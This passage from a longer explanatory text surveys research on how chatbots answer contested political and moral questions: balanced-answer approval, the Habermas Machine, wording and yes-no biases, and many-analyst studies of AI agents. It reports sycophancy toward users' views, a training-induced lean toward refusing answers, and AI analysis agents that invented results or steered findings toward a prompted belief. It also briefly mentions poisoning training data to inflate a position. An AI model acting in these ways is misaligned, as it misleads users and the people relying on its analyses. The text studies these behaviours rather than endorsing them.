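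Sorting people separately on each issue was worthwhile because most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, and views on labour unions and the death penalty were largely unrelated to the main division between liberals and conservatives. A developer who balanced every answer between those two camps would therefore misjudge who disagrees with whom on some issues.

### The Habermas Machine

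Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier built an AI system to write statements that a divided group could endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works like this:

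1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats these predictions as votes in an election and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank those drafts and privately criticise the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and they vote again.

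In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a participant whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning the comparison. Group members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. This lead is modest, given that the human mediators weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the system and the mediators summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly.

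People's own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average after people used the system, but not when they only read each other's opinions. Groups also converged after a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the cause may be mediation itself rather than anything special about AI.

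A system that looks for wide approval could just write what the majority thinks. To check for this, the researchers estimated how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. Even so, majorities gained members more often than minorities did.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people demographically representative of the UK. After deliberating, 51% wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, up from 39%. Views on Brexit didn't change. People can evidently endorse a group statement without giving up their own position, perhaps because they think it describes the whole group fairly.

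*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the follow-up paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), explains that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". For the admissions dispute, a statement might read, "We agree that the university considers race and that hardship should count. We disagree about whether considering race is discrimination." Both sides could accept that, even though each rejects the other's framing.

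The follow-up also describes problems that could arise outside an experiment. Statements meant to win the approval of thousands of people might be so bland that they have almost no content. To prevent this, the researchers suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. People might also misstate their opinions to sway the result, as voters sometimes do, and the researchers don't know how well the system would work if they did.

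*Habermolt* (2026) takes up another limit. However fast the mediator is, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so its proposal is to have AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves time, but a person who never reads the discussion has no chance to be persuaded by it, or to notice that her representative has misunderstood her. Many people may not want even the milder version. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a separate study in which participants were less willing to take part in deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. (That study didn't show them what an AI mediator would actually write.)

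Critics also doubt that agreement is the right target. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with free communication. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* says AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. These objections apply less to a chatbot that answers one person's question, since there is no group discussion for it to replace.

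### Approval and accuracy

Both sides can approve of a false answer if they share the same mistake, and measuring their approval won't reveal it. Two doctors who believed in the four humours might have disagreed about whether to bleed a patient or give him a purgative. An answer that presented both treatments fairly would have pleased them equally, but they might both have disliked one that said humours don't cause illness.

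Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They add that facts and values are hard to separate in most real controversies, because people also disagree about which sources to trust. They hypothesize that inaccurate answers will be less popular because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, but they leave testing this to future work.

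The hypothesis is plausible for errors that hurt one side, if somebody on that side knows enough to spot them. An opponent of carbon taxes will probably object to an inflated estimate of their benefits. But a participant who reads a 150-word answer in a survey has little reason to check a statistic, and none of the seven statements was about the response's accuracy. Experiments in which people found an unreliable AI adviser persuasive also suggest that people's approval of an answer is a poor test of whether it is true.

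The Habermas Machine has the same weakness. It doesn't check facts, and the citizens' assembly left out the usual expert testimony, so a misinformed group could have endorsed an inaccurate statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the system as suited to participants who are already informed. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues propose giving people balanced briefings or an AI assistant that answers factual questions, but they warn that whoever supplies the information could use it to silence minority views. A proceduralist who adds an accuracy check also has to rely on the realist's claim that some answers are right regardless of what people think.

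### Which sides count

Somebody has to decide whose approval to measure. Stray thinks a chatbot asked about the shape of the earth would waste everyone's time if it always gave flat-earthers equal space. But he thinks it should include their best arguments if the person asking is a flat-earther or if a policy depends on the question, and he hopes the better arguments will win. He calls choosing which groups matter perhaps the most challenging part of his proposal. This choice is also open to abuse, since someone could plant material in a model's training data to make a position look more popular than it is.

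One remedy is to include positions because enough people hold them, rather than because they seem plausible. Stray and colleagues suggest dividing a population into a fixed number of sides and guaranteeing representation to any group that is large and united enough. With 1,000 people and four sides, a group of 250 with similar views would qualify. The developer still has to choose the population and the number of sides. Stray repeatedly asked a small model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, until he had one answer that leaned towards no, one that leaned towards yes, and one that gave arguments for both. He expected the two sides' approval to be most equal for the third answer, but a survey of Americans might favour a different answer from a survey of Israelis and Palestinians.

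Measuring approval also gives equal standing to positions that may not deserve it. In 1850, a survey of American voters about slavery would have left out enslaved people, and an answer with maximum equal approval would have had to satisfy slaveholders as much as abolitionists. Rawls could exclude the slaveholders' position as unreasonable, but maximum equal approval doesn't test whether a position is reasonable.

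Stray replies that equal approval reflects the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, and doesn't imply that the views are equally good. He and his colleagues add that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy, though they would exclude some material, such as incitement to imminent violence. They also consider the objection that equal treatment preserves inequalities of power, and answer that the measure gives a small group as much say as a large one, that favouring the weaker side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. These are good reasons for a widely used chatbot to keep talking to everyone, but they don't show that the answer most acceptable to slaveholders and abolitionists in 1850 would have been a good answer about slavery.

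### People who deny that there are two sides

One participant who read a balanced response about school vouchers objected, "There are not two sides of this coin". This person thought that presenting two sides was itself a false claim about the issue. Many people on both sides of the abortion debate feel the same way about balanced answers to it.

Few participants in the study by Stray and colleagues complained of false balance. Participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced responses, compared with 7% of the default ones, and about a tenth of those who strongly disliked a balanced response made this complaint. But these figures cover only very low ratings, and the 26% fall in conservatives' approval on abortion suggests that more conservatives had milder objections.

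A proceduralist can point out that the balanced response still did better across both sides than either one-sided case. That is a good argument for a developer who has to serve everyone, but it gives the participant who objected no reason to think he was wrong about vouchers. He can also fairly say that the developer has rejected his view that the other side doesn't deserve a hearing.

### The question that defines the sides

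Before Stray and colleagues could measure either side's approval, they had to choose the canonical question that defined the sides. For gun control, they found three common poll questions: whether people would choose protecting gun rights or controlling gun violence, whether they favoured stricter gun laws, and whether they thought it was more important to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership. They preferred the third, which pollsters had asked in 39 surveys, and based their own question on it: "Should the government impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights?"

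Someone who wants both stricter background checks and a broad right to own guns would struggle to answer that question, but would readily say yes to stricter laws. The wording can therefore move people from one side to the other. Even a small difference can do this, as in the question on student debt. The published canonical question mentions cancelling $10,000 of debt, but the positions that participants chose between mention no amount. A person could support cancelling $10,000 and oppose cancelling all of it.

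The canonical questions also sort people by the policy they support, but people who dispute a framing may divide along other lines. One supporter of race-conscious admissions may say that the policy discriminates and that the discrimination is justified, while another may deny that it discriminates. Both would be on the same side in the study, and averaging their scores would hide their disagreement about the word "discriminates".

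Stray and colleagues defend their questions as close to those in established surveys, which makes the results easy to compare with past polls. But people can dispute familiar wording too. The researchers also suggest identifying the opposing sides from data in future, for example by grouping people by how they vote on statements written by users, as the online platform Pol.is already does. Someone who thinks a question is badly put can then say so in a statement, and the votes will show how many others agree.

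## Whether AI answers change when only the wording changes

Suppose an AI system says that race-conscious admissions are unfair, then says they are fair when someone asks the same question in different words. The sceptic can reasonably conclude that neither answer was worth much. If the answer changes only when the meaning does, that supports the conditional view that answers should depend on what a question means and assumes. Either result is evidence about the AI system more than about the question. The question may still have an answer even if the system answers it inconsistently, and a system that answers consistently can still be wrong.

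### How much wording changes people's answers

Donald Rugg (1941) reported a poll that asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should allow them. Among people with an opinion, 54% would forbid the speeches but 75% would not allow them, although the two answers seem to mean the same thing. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and described it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In 1974, about 28% would forbid the speeches and 44% would not allow them, so Americans had become more tolerant but the gap remained. One plausible explanation is that people without strong views say no to both questions because forbidding and allowing both sound like taking action.

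Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the first. Another group read that under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first, although its outcome was the same. (Someone might read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the descriptions aren't quite equivalent.)

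An AI system's answers could therefore vary somewhat with wording and still be as consistent as people's. The more important questions are whether they vary more than people's do, and whether the system has a stable position despite this variation.

### Two tests

The test of stability under paraphrase is to reword a question without changing its meaning. The answer should make the same claims, so if the rewording reverses the question, "yes" should become "no".

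The test of responsiveness is to change what the question assumes. The answer should address the new assumption, but its claims about the world should stay the same.

Take this pair of questions, and suppose that the rise in the minimum wage destroyed no jobs:

- "Did the rise in the minimum wage destroy jobs?"
- "Why did the rise in the minimum wage destroy jobs?"

One could test stability by replacing "destroy" with "eliminate" in each question. The answers should still be "no" and "it didn't". Comparing the answers to the two original questions tests responsiveness. A chatbot fails this test if it answers "no" to the "did" question but lists three causes in reply to the "why" question. It could still pass the stability test by listing the same three causes however people phrase the "why" question. A chatbot that replies "Economists disagree" to everything is also stable, but it never corrects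 the false presupposition.

When people dispute a question's framing, they may also disagree about which test applies. An opponent of race-conscious admissions may think that "discriminating" and "taking account of obstacles" describe the same policy, so swapping them is only a paraphrase, while a supporter may think the swap changes what the question presupposes. Whoever is right, a chatbot's description of the policy shouldn't depend on which phrase the user chose. If two users ask about the same policy, and the chatbot condemns discrimination in one conversation and endorses taking account of obstacles in the other without identifying the policy they both meant, it has only adopted each user's framing.

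### Rewording a political questionnaire

In the Political Compass Test, people agree or disagree, strongly or not, with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) kept the propositions the same but worded the request for a response in ten ways, for instance by asking for a model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Across the ten versions, Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

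Chance doesn't explain this, because the researchers set the models to give the same answer whenever they received the same prompt. But that setting exaggerates small effects. A model that assigns two answers almost equal probability always gives the likelier one, so a small change in wording can switch its answer. Both models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side under every wording, although their scores moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

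Some of the instability may come from forcing models to choose. When Röttger and colleagues removed the instruction to pick an option, even the most compliant of ten models did not pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 such responses, 63% gave arguments for both sides.

Changes that carry even less meaning can affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Delphi's answers were also sensitive to small changes.

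Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They put together about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including translations and paraphrases, and measured how much each model's probabilities for the possible answers changed. A score of 0 means no change. On a question with two possible answers, a model that flips completely between them scores about 0.46. On controversial American topics, large models were at least as consistent as the human participants, 81 of whom answered the paraphrases.

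These results conflict less than they seem to, because Moore and colleagues focused on larger models and averaged the changes, while Röttger and colleagues counted every proposition on which any two of ten versions disagreed. One weakness of the averages is that a model that always gave "yes" and "no" equal probability would look perfectly consistent.

Moore and colleagues also found that the models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Chatbot models and people both varied more on euthanasia than on women's rights. Part of this comparison used related questions rather than paraphrases, and some variation there is reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal.

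Even careful researchers can mistake a change of meaning for a paraphrase. Moore and colleagues checked 657 English questions on controversial topics and removed three paraphrases that had subtly changed the meaning. One original question asked whether the government should provide a route to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and its paraphrase asked whether offering one is the government's responsibility. Someone could consistently say that the government should provide a route but has no responsibility to do so.

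### Answering no both ways

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people on moral dilemmas. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports an experiment in which researchers adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers asked people and four language models both about doing something and about not doing it. The average gap between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

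Answering no to both questions isn't always a contradiction. If a man may either stay in a meeting or leave to help his roommate, he does nothing wrong either way. But the human participants could have reasoned like this too, and their answers barely shifted. That doesn't show that people are immune to this bias, since Rugg's gap of 21 points falls within the models' range.

Cheung and colleagues traced the bias to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had a strong bias towards "no". The version without that training didn't, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. Moore and colleagues likewise found that models were more consistent before they became chatbots. The people who rate answers may prefer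 cautious ones, which could explain the bias towards "no".

### Finding out what moved the answer

A model that answers no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or rejecting whatever someone proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in 1.35 million trials using 20 moral dilemmas. It tested ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models with different amounts of reasoning, making 23 versions in all.

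In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the sake of a better outcome. Let *d* be the probability that a model favours this course when asked whether it approves, minus the probability that it favours it when asked whether it opposes. A consistent model scores 0. One that always answers no scores −1, and one that always answers yes scores 1. Huang measured *d* with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first:

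- word effect = (*d* with yes first + *d* with no first) / 2
- position effect = (*d* with yes first − *d* with no first) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 with "yes" first, which splits into a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. The score with "no" first must therefore have been about −0.49. The model was drawn both to the word "no" and to the last option, so the two effects added up when "no" came last and partly cancelled when it came first. (Huang warns that some of the data behind these figures were incomplete.)

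Neutrality doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, even though someone who neither approves nor opposes should answer no to both questions. To check for a preference like this, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, such as A and B, and balanced their order and meaning. The model then had no clear preference for rejecting the proposal.

GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. Without reasoning, it scored −0.08 on the ordinary yes-or-no test, which looks almost perfectly consistent. With neutral labels, it had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative answer, whichever way round the question was asked. The ordinary test can't separate this preference from a pull towards the word "no", so the two may cancel out in that score. Reasoning reduced the preference to 0.22.

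Every version of every model had at least one measurable bias of this kind, although Huang didn't adjust for the large number of comparisons. Reasoning reduced the bias in some cases, and moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned as much as possible.

A small bias may only mean that the questions were easy for the model. Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, and calculated a stance θ between −1 and 1 for each dilemma. The probability that a model favours the rule-breaking course is then roughly

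*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*))

where *m* is how far the wording pushes the model, and *s* is how gradually its answers change as its stance does. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. If the model is evenly torn (θ = 0), the two wordings give probabilities of 73% and 27%. If it strongly favours one course (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%. The wording pushes equally hard in both cases, but it changes the answer much more often when the model is undecided.

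If this is right, wording should matter most on the questions people find hardest, which fits the results on euthanasia. It also suggests that an undecided model should explain that the case is close, because a bare yes or no hides this.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words, and other models recorded which course of action each response chose. Two families of judge models agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored, which shows that the decisions were clear but not that they were stable. The decisions also closely matched the separate acceptability ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87, which is better evidence of stability. So on these dilemmas, the models seem to have fairly stable leanings that yes-or-no questions distort, which counts against the sceptical view that the answers are arbitrary. But the dilemmas were well known and Huang never changed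 the stories, so the study doesn't show what happens when a question's presuppositions change.

### When doing nothing has a different result

Two versions of a question can offer the same two outcomes but differ in which one happens if the person deciding does nothing. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a driver who hits a deer and leaves it in agony. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to do it and the driver can intervene. A model that answers no to both "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?" lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

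The researchers wrote 218 pairs like this, on dilemmas where a language model playing five kinds of moral philosopher had disagreed with itself. These are some of their results:

| Model | Chose inaction both times | Chose action both times | Chose the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
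| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

On average, the eight models in the main experiment chose inaction both times on about 30% of the dilemmas where the imaginary philosophers disagreed, compared with 17% of a random sample from the full set. This is further evidence that models are least stable where moral views conflict.

Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the rate from 30% to 14%, but the rate of choosing action both times rose from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the reversed situation before giving a final answer raised the first rate to 57%. The researchers suspect that the models rationalised the tentative answer they had to give first.

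These pairs aren't strict paraphrases. Many people think causing a death is worse than allowing one, or that they should be slow to interfere with a friend's decisions. Someone with these beliefs can answer no to both questions about the deer without contradicting herself. Lee and colleagues count such answers as biased, which is fair only if it makes no moral difference who has to act. The main experiment allowed only yes-or-no answers, so a model could not include a principle that would justify them.

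### Asking in another language

Translation changes the words of a question but should keep its meaning. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Each model then rated how favourable its own descriptions were. This method is closer to how people use chatbots than a political questionnaire is, because the researchers didn't ask the models for opinions.

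The ratings differed mainly on a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, with answers in English, French and Spanish closer to the progressive end. Answers in Chinese were relatively favourable to China, while answers in Russian were relatively critical of the West. The country where a company built the model mattered too.

These influences are hard to separate. YandexGPT supports Russian and English but not Spanish, for example, so averages for different languages cover different models. A model may also use a rating scale differently in another language. The data are from late 2024, so newer models may differ. But *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) also found that individual models answered differently across languages when given dilemmas about which people a self-driving car should spare. Moore and colleagues found large models fairly consistent across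 English, Chinese, German and Japanese, perhaps because they asked direct questions with fixed options, whereas a description of a politician leaves a model much more freedom in what to mention.

Some differences between a model's answers in different languages are harmless. A person who asks in Japanese whether something is legal probably wants to know about Japanese law. But if a model describes the same politician as a reformer in one language and a troublemaker in another, at least one group of readers is getting an incomplete description.

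### When the same words come from different people

A chatbot may also change its answer to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. People can reveal their views through loaded wording, outright statements, or earlier conversations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches their views. Training on such preferences can therefore reward agreement. Sycophancy differs from the bias that Huang measured, because the models in that study had no information about the user's opinion.

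Researchers at Princeton tested whether earlier conversations affected ChatGPT's answers just before the American midterm elections in November 2026. In the study, described in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races let their ChatGPT accounts be used to send questions. The researchers sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer again, so they repeated questions to measure how much the answers varied when the memory setting stayed the same. Two AI judges then rated each answer's partisan slant from −3 to 3, without knowing whether memory was on.

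With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on the scale. The judges found only 2 outright recommendations in 576 ChatGPT answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised rather than their tone or sources.

The effect is small, and the researchers describe the analysis as preliminary. The analysis may understate how much the answers depend on the user, because a chatbot often has access to a person's name and rough location even with memory off. A slant this small would be almost impossible for a user to notice, but it could matter if it affects millions of people in the same way.

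The audit included some questions where personal information is relevant and some where it isn't. If ChatGPT remembers that a user cares about farm subsidies, it can reasonably mention them when she asks which candidate would suit her. But her party shouldn't affect the answer when she asks how tariffs have affected the country. The average slant doesn't show which kind of question produced it.

### Which changes are faults

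An answer should never depend on the order of the options, their labels, or whether someone asks for a "view" or an "opinion", because no reasonable reading of a question makes these relevant. Answering yes to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" is also a fault. A neutral respondent can reasonably answer no to both, but a chatbot should say that it is neutral.

A different answer is appropriate when the new wording or context affects what the person is asking. A minister who has named a poverty line should get an answer that uses it. In the deer case, a model that treats acting as worse than failing to act can answer differently from one that considers only the outcome, as long as it explains why.

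A chatbot is at fault when it silently adopts a loaded presupposition. If it tells a museum's critic when the "stolen" sculptures will go back, and tells the museum's director how the museum lawfully acquired them, each person gets an answer that fits their question without learning that the other answer exists.

### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would test both stability and responsiveness on questions whose framing people dispute. Supporters and opponents of race-conscious admissions could first agree on a set of paraphrases that preserve the meaning, then write versions with different presuppositions, including some that only one side accepts. Models would answer each wording several times in their own words, and readers who couldn't see the questions would list the claims in every answer. Stray and colleagues included charged questions in their study of balanced answers,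 but they measured how much people approved of the answers rather than whether the claims changed.

The sceptic's charge of arbitrariness would be right if the claims changed about as much between paraphrases as between different framings. The conditional view would be supported if paraphrasing a question changed the claims no more than repeating it did, while a new framing changed which assumptions the answer stated or rejected. The results would also support the sceptic if a model made the same claims under every paraphrase but changed them to suit each new framing without saying so.

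## Whether factual questions have one answer once the data are fixed

Disputed framings can cause trouble for factual questions as well as questions about values, but some factual questions can be answered once their terms are specified. Someone who asks whether extreme poverty has fallen, for example, can name a poverty line and a time span and then find the answer in the World Bank's figures. To test how consistently the same data and question lead to the same answer, researchers have given both to many analysts, at first human teams and more recently AI systems.

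### Red cards in football

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams of researchers whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had played under during their careers. Two people who didn't know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

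Twenty teams found that dark-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant difference. The teams' estimates, as odds ratios, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for players with very light skin. The teams controlled for 21 different combinations of other variables, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor their colleagues' ratings of the analyses readily explained why the results differed.

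The split of 20 to 9 makes the disagreement look worse than it was. A result is statistically significant, roughly, if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. A team that finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none, and two teams can reach the same estimate but differ on whether it is significant because one allowed for more uncertainty. No team found a significant difference in the other direction. The range of the estimates is more worrying, because a reader who saw only the highest would think the odds were nearly three times as high for dark-skinned players.

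### Which quantity to estimate

Some of this spread arose because the question was ambiguous. It could mean "Do dark-skinned players get more red cards?" or "Do referees treat dark-skinned players more harshly than light-skinned players who behave the same way?" These questions have different estimands, which are the exact quantities a statistical analysis is meant to estimate.

The following invented numbers show how much the choice can matter:

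| Position | Dark-skinned players | Light-skinned players |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 56 red cards in 8,000 games (7 per 1,000) | 16 red cards in 2,000 games (8 per 1,000) |
| Forwards | 4 red cards in 2,000 games (2 per 1,000) | 24 red cards in 8,000 games (3 per 1,000) |
| Everyone | 60 red cards in 10,000 games (6 per 1,000) | 40 red cards in 10,000 games (4 per 1,000) |

Overall, dark-skinned players get 2 more red cards per 1,000 games. But dark-skinned defenders get fewer than light-skinned defenders, and the same is true of forwards. An analyst who adjusts for position compares players within each position and then averages the differences. If both positions count equally, the result is

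½ × (7 − 8) + ½ × (2 − 3) = −1 per 1,000 games.

The sign reverses because the dark-skinned players in this example mostly play in defence, where red cards are more common.

Both calculations are correct and defensible. Adjusting for position makes sense for someone who wants to know how referees treat two players doing the same job. But if coaches put dark-skinned players in defence because of a stereotype, someone who wants to know how much skin colour harms a player over his career should not adjust for position, because that would leave out part of the harm. People who disagree about what counts as discrimination may therefore disagree about which variables to adjust for, and a reader who sees only the final number won't know about that disagreement.

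Judging by their reports, the 29 teams read the question in at least four ways. Most looked for discrimination, some compared raw rates, some searched for whatever best predicted red cards, and some deliberately tried unorthodox methods. If the question is only about discrimination, hundreds of versions of the analysis give a much narrower range of results than the teams did.

### Specification curves

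Even with a fixed estimand, an analyst has to decide which games to leave out, how to classify a player who changes position, and how to calculate the uncertainty. A specification is a complete set of such choices, and a multiverse analysis covers every defensible specification. Researchers often present the results as a specification curve, which plots the estimates from lowest to highest above a chart of the choices behind each one.

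If the whole curve lies above zero, the direction of the result doesn't depend on any of the choices. If it crosses zero, readers can use the chart to find the choices worth arguing about. However, the share of specifications on each side of zero is not the probability that the claim is true. A researcher who includes ten nearly identical specifications counts the same approach ten times. Someone also has to decide which specifications are defensible, just as someone has to choose the framings for a conditional answer.

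### Immigration and support for welfare

In a later study, Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same data on whether immigration affects public support for social policies. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect, as Gao and Xiao (2026) note in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) report in *ForkSCOPE* that the features of the analyses that Breznau and colleagues identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results, and that 95.2% remained unexplained.

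The rest wasn't necessarily random. Balaji and colleagues argue that lists of choices miss decisions that nobody anticipated, or that an analyst made in the code but didn't report. For example, a team might drop every respondent who skipped one question without mentioning it in its report.

The teams' expectations may also have affected their results. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) compared 42 of the teams, labelling each anti-immigration or pro-immigration. The anti-immigration teams tended to find that immigration reduces support for welfare, and the pro-immigration teams that it increases support. The two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The labels are rough because they are based on how strongly each team believed beforehand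 that immigration reduces support for welfare, and a person can believe that and still favour immigration.

### Five thousand analyses by AI

Human studies like these take months or years to organise. AI agents can do the same work in minutes, and researchers can change one instruction at a time to see what difference it makes. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 such analyses, run with four language models on three datasets. The first was the data on red cards. The second came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the agents tested whether the assistance made them slower. The third came from a long-running American survey, and the agents tested whether people who watch more television news have policy opinions that fit their declared ideology more closely.

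Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for each dataset, but the agents chose everything else. There were five sets of instructions:

- **Neutral:** analyse the hypothesis rigorously.
- **Sceptical:** the hypothesis is probably false.
- **Enthusiastic:** the hypothesis is true, and the data should confirm it.
- **Confirmation-seeking:** search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour.
- **Strongly confirmation-seeking:** the same, with the added message that supporting the hypothesis was the main goal, however the agent managed it.

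An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected those that had, for example, invented results or estimated the wrong quantity. The 67% that passed still reached opposite conclusions. On television news, they disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

The instructions also made a large difference. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was higher among the strongly confirmation-seeking agents than among the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. Auditing narrowed the gap without closing it, although the auditor rejected 57% of the strongly confirmation-seeking runs and only 21% of the sceptical ones.

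An expectation alone had much less effect. The enthusiastic agents supported the hypothesis only modestly more often than the sceptical ones. This suggests that users distort an AI system's analysis less by telling it what they believe than by asking it to find evidence for that belief.

The most extreme instructions invited selective analysis, so the 66-point gap doesn't measure how far honest analysts disagree. The auditor was also an imperfect filter. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models doing the analyses, so it may have shared their blind spots. All four models date from 2025. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to choose between defensible methods.

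The estimand for red cards was also less fixed than it sounds, because it was an "adjusted" difference in risk and the agents chose what to adjust for. In the invented example above, that choice alone reverses the result. The programming trial had a more exact estimand, and random assignment makes adjustment less important, so the disagreement there is harder to attribute to an unclear question.

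### When a belief is enough

Miao and colleagues found that beliefs could matter more. They gave each of 160 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of four questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects weight. Half the agents on each question received one belief about it, and the other half an opposing belief. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to look for a particular result. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report.

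On all four questions, the reports leaned towards the agents' assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 2.0 percentage points, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years to remove any real relationship. The two sides still differed by 0.8 points, a gap that must have come from how they analysed the data.

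The pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents' results barely differed in the first round. The gap grew as the agents tried more models, and grew again when they chose which result to report. In one case, two agents got almost the same negative result from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries were probably distorting it and planned to adjust for them. That concern was reasonable, but it applied equally to both agents' results.

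This may explain why expectations had so little effect in the study by Bertran and colleagues. The agents in the later study had to try a hundred models and were instructed at the start of every round to recall their perspective. A belief probably has more influence when an analyst has more opportunities to act on it.

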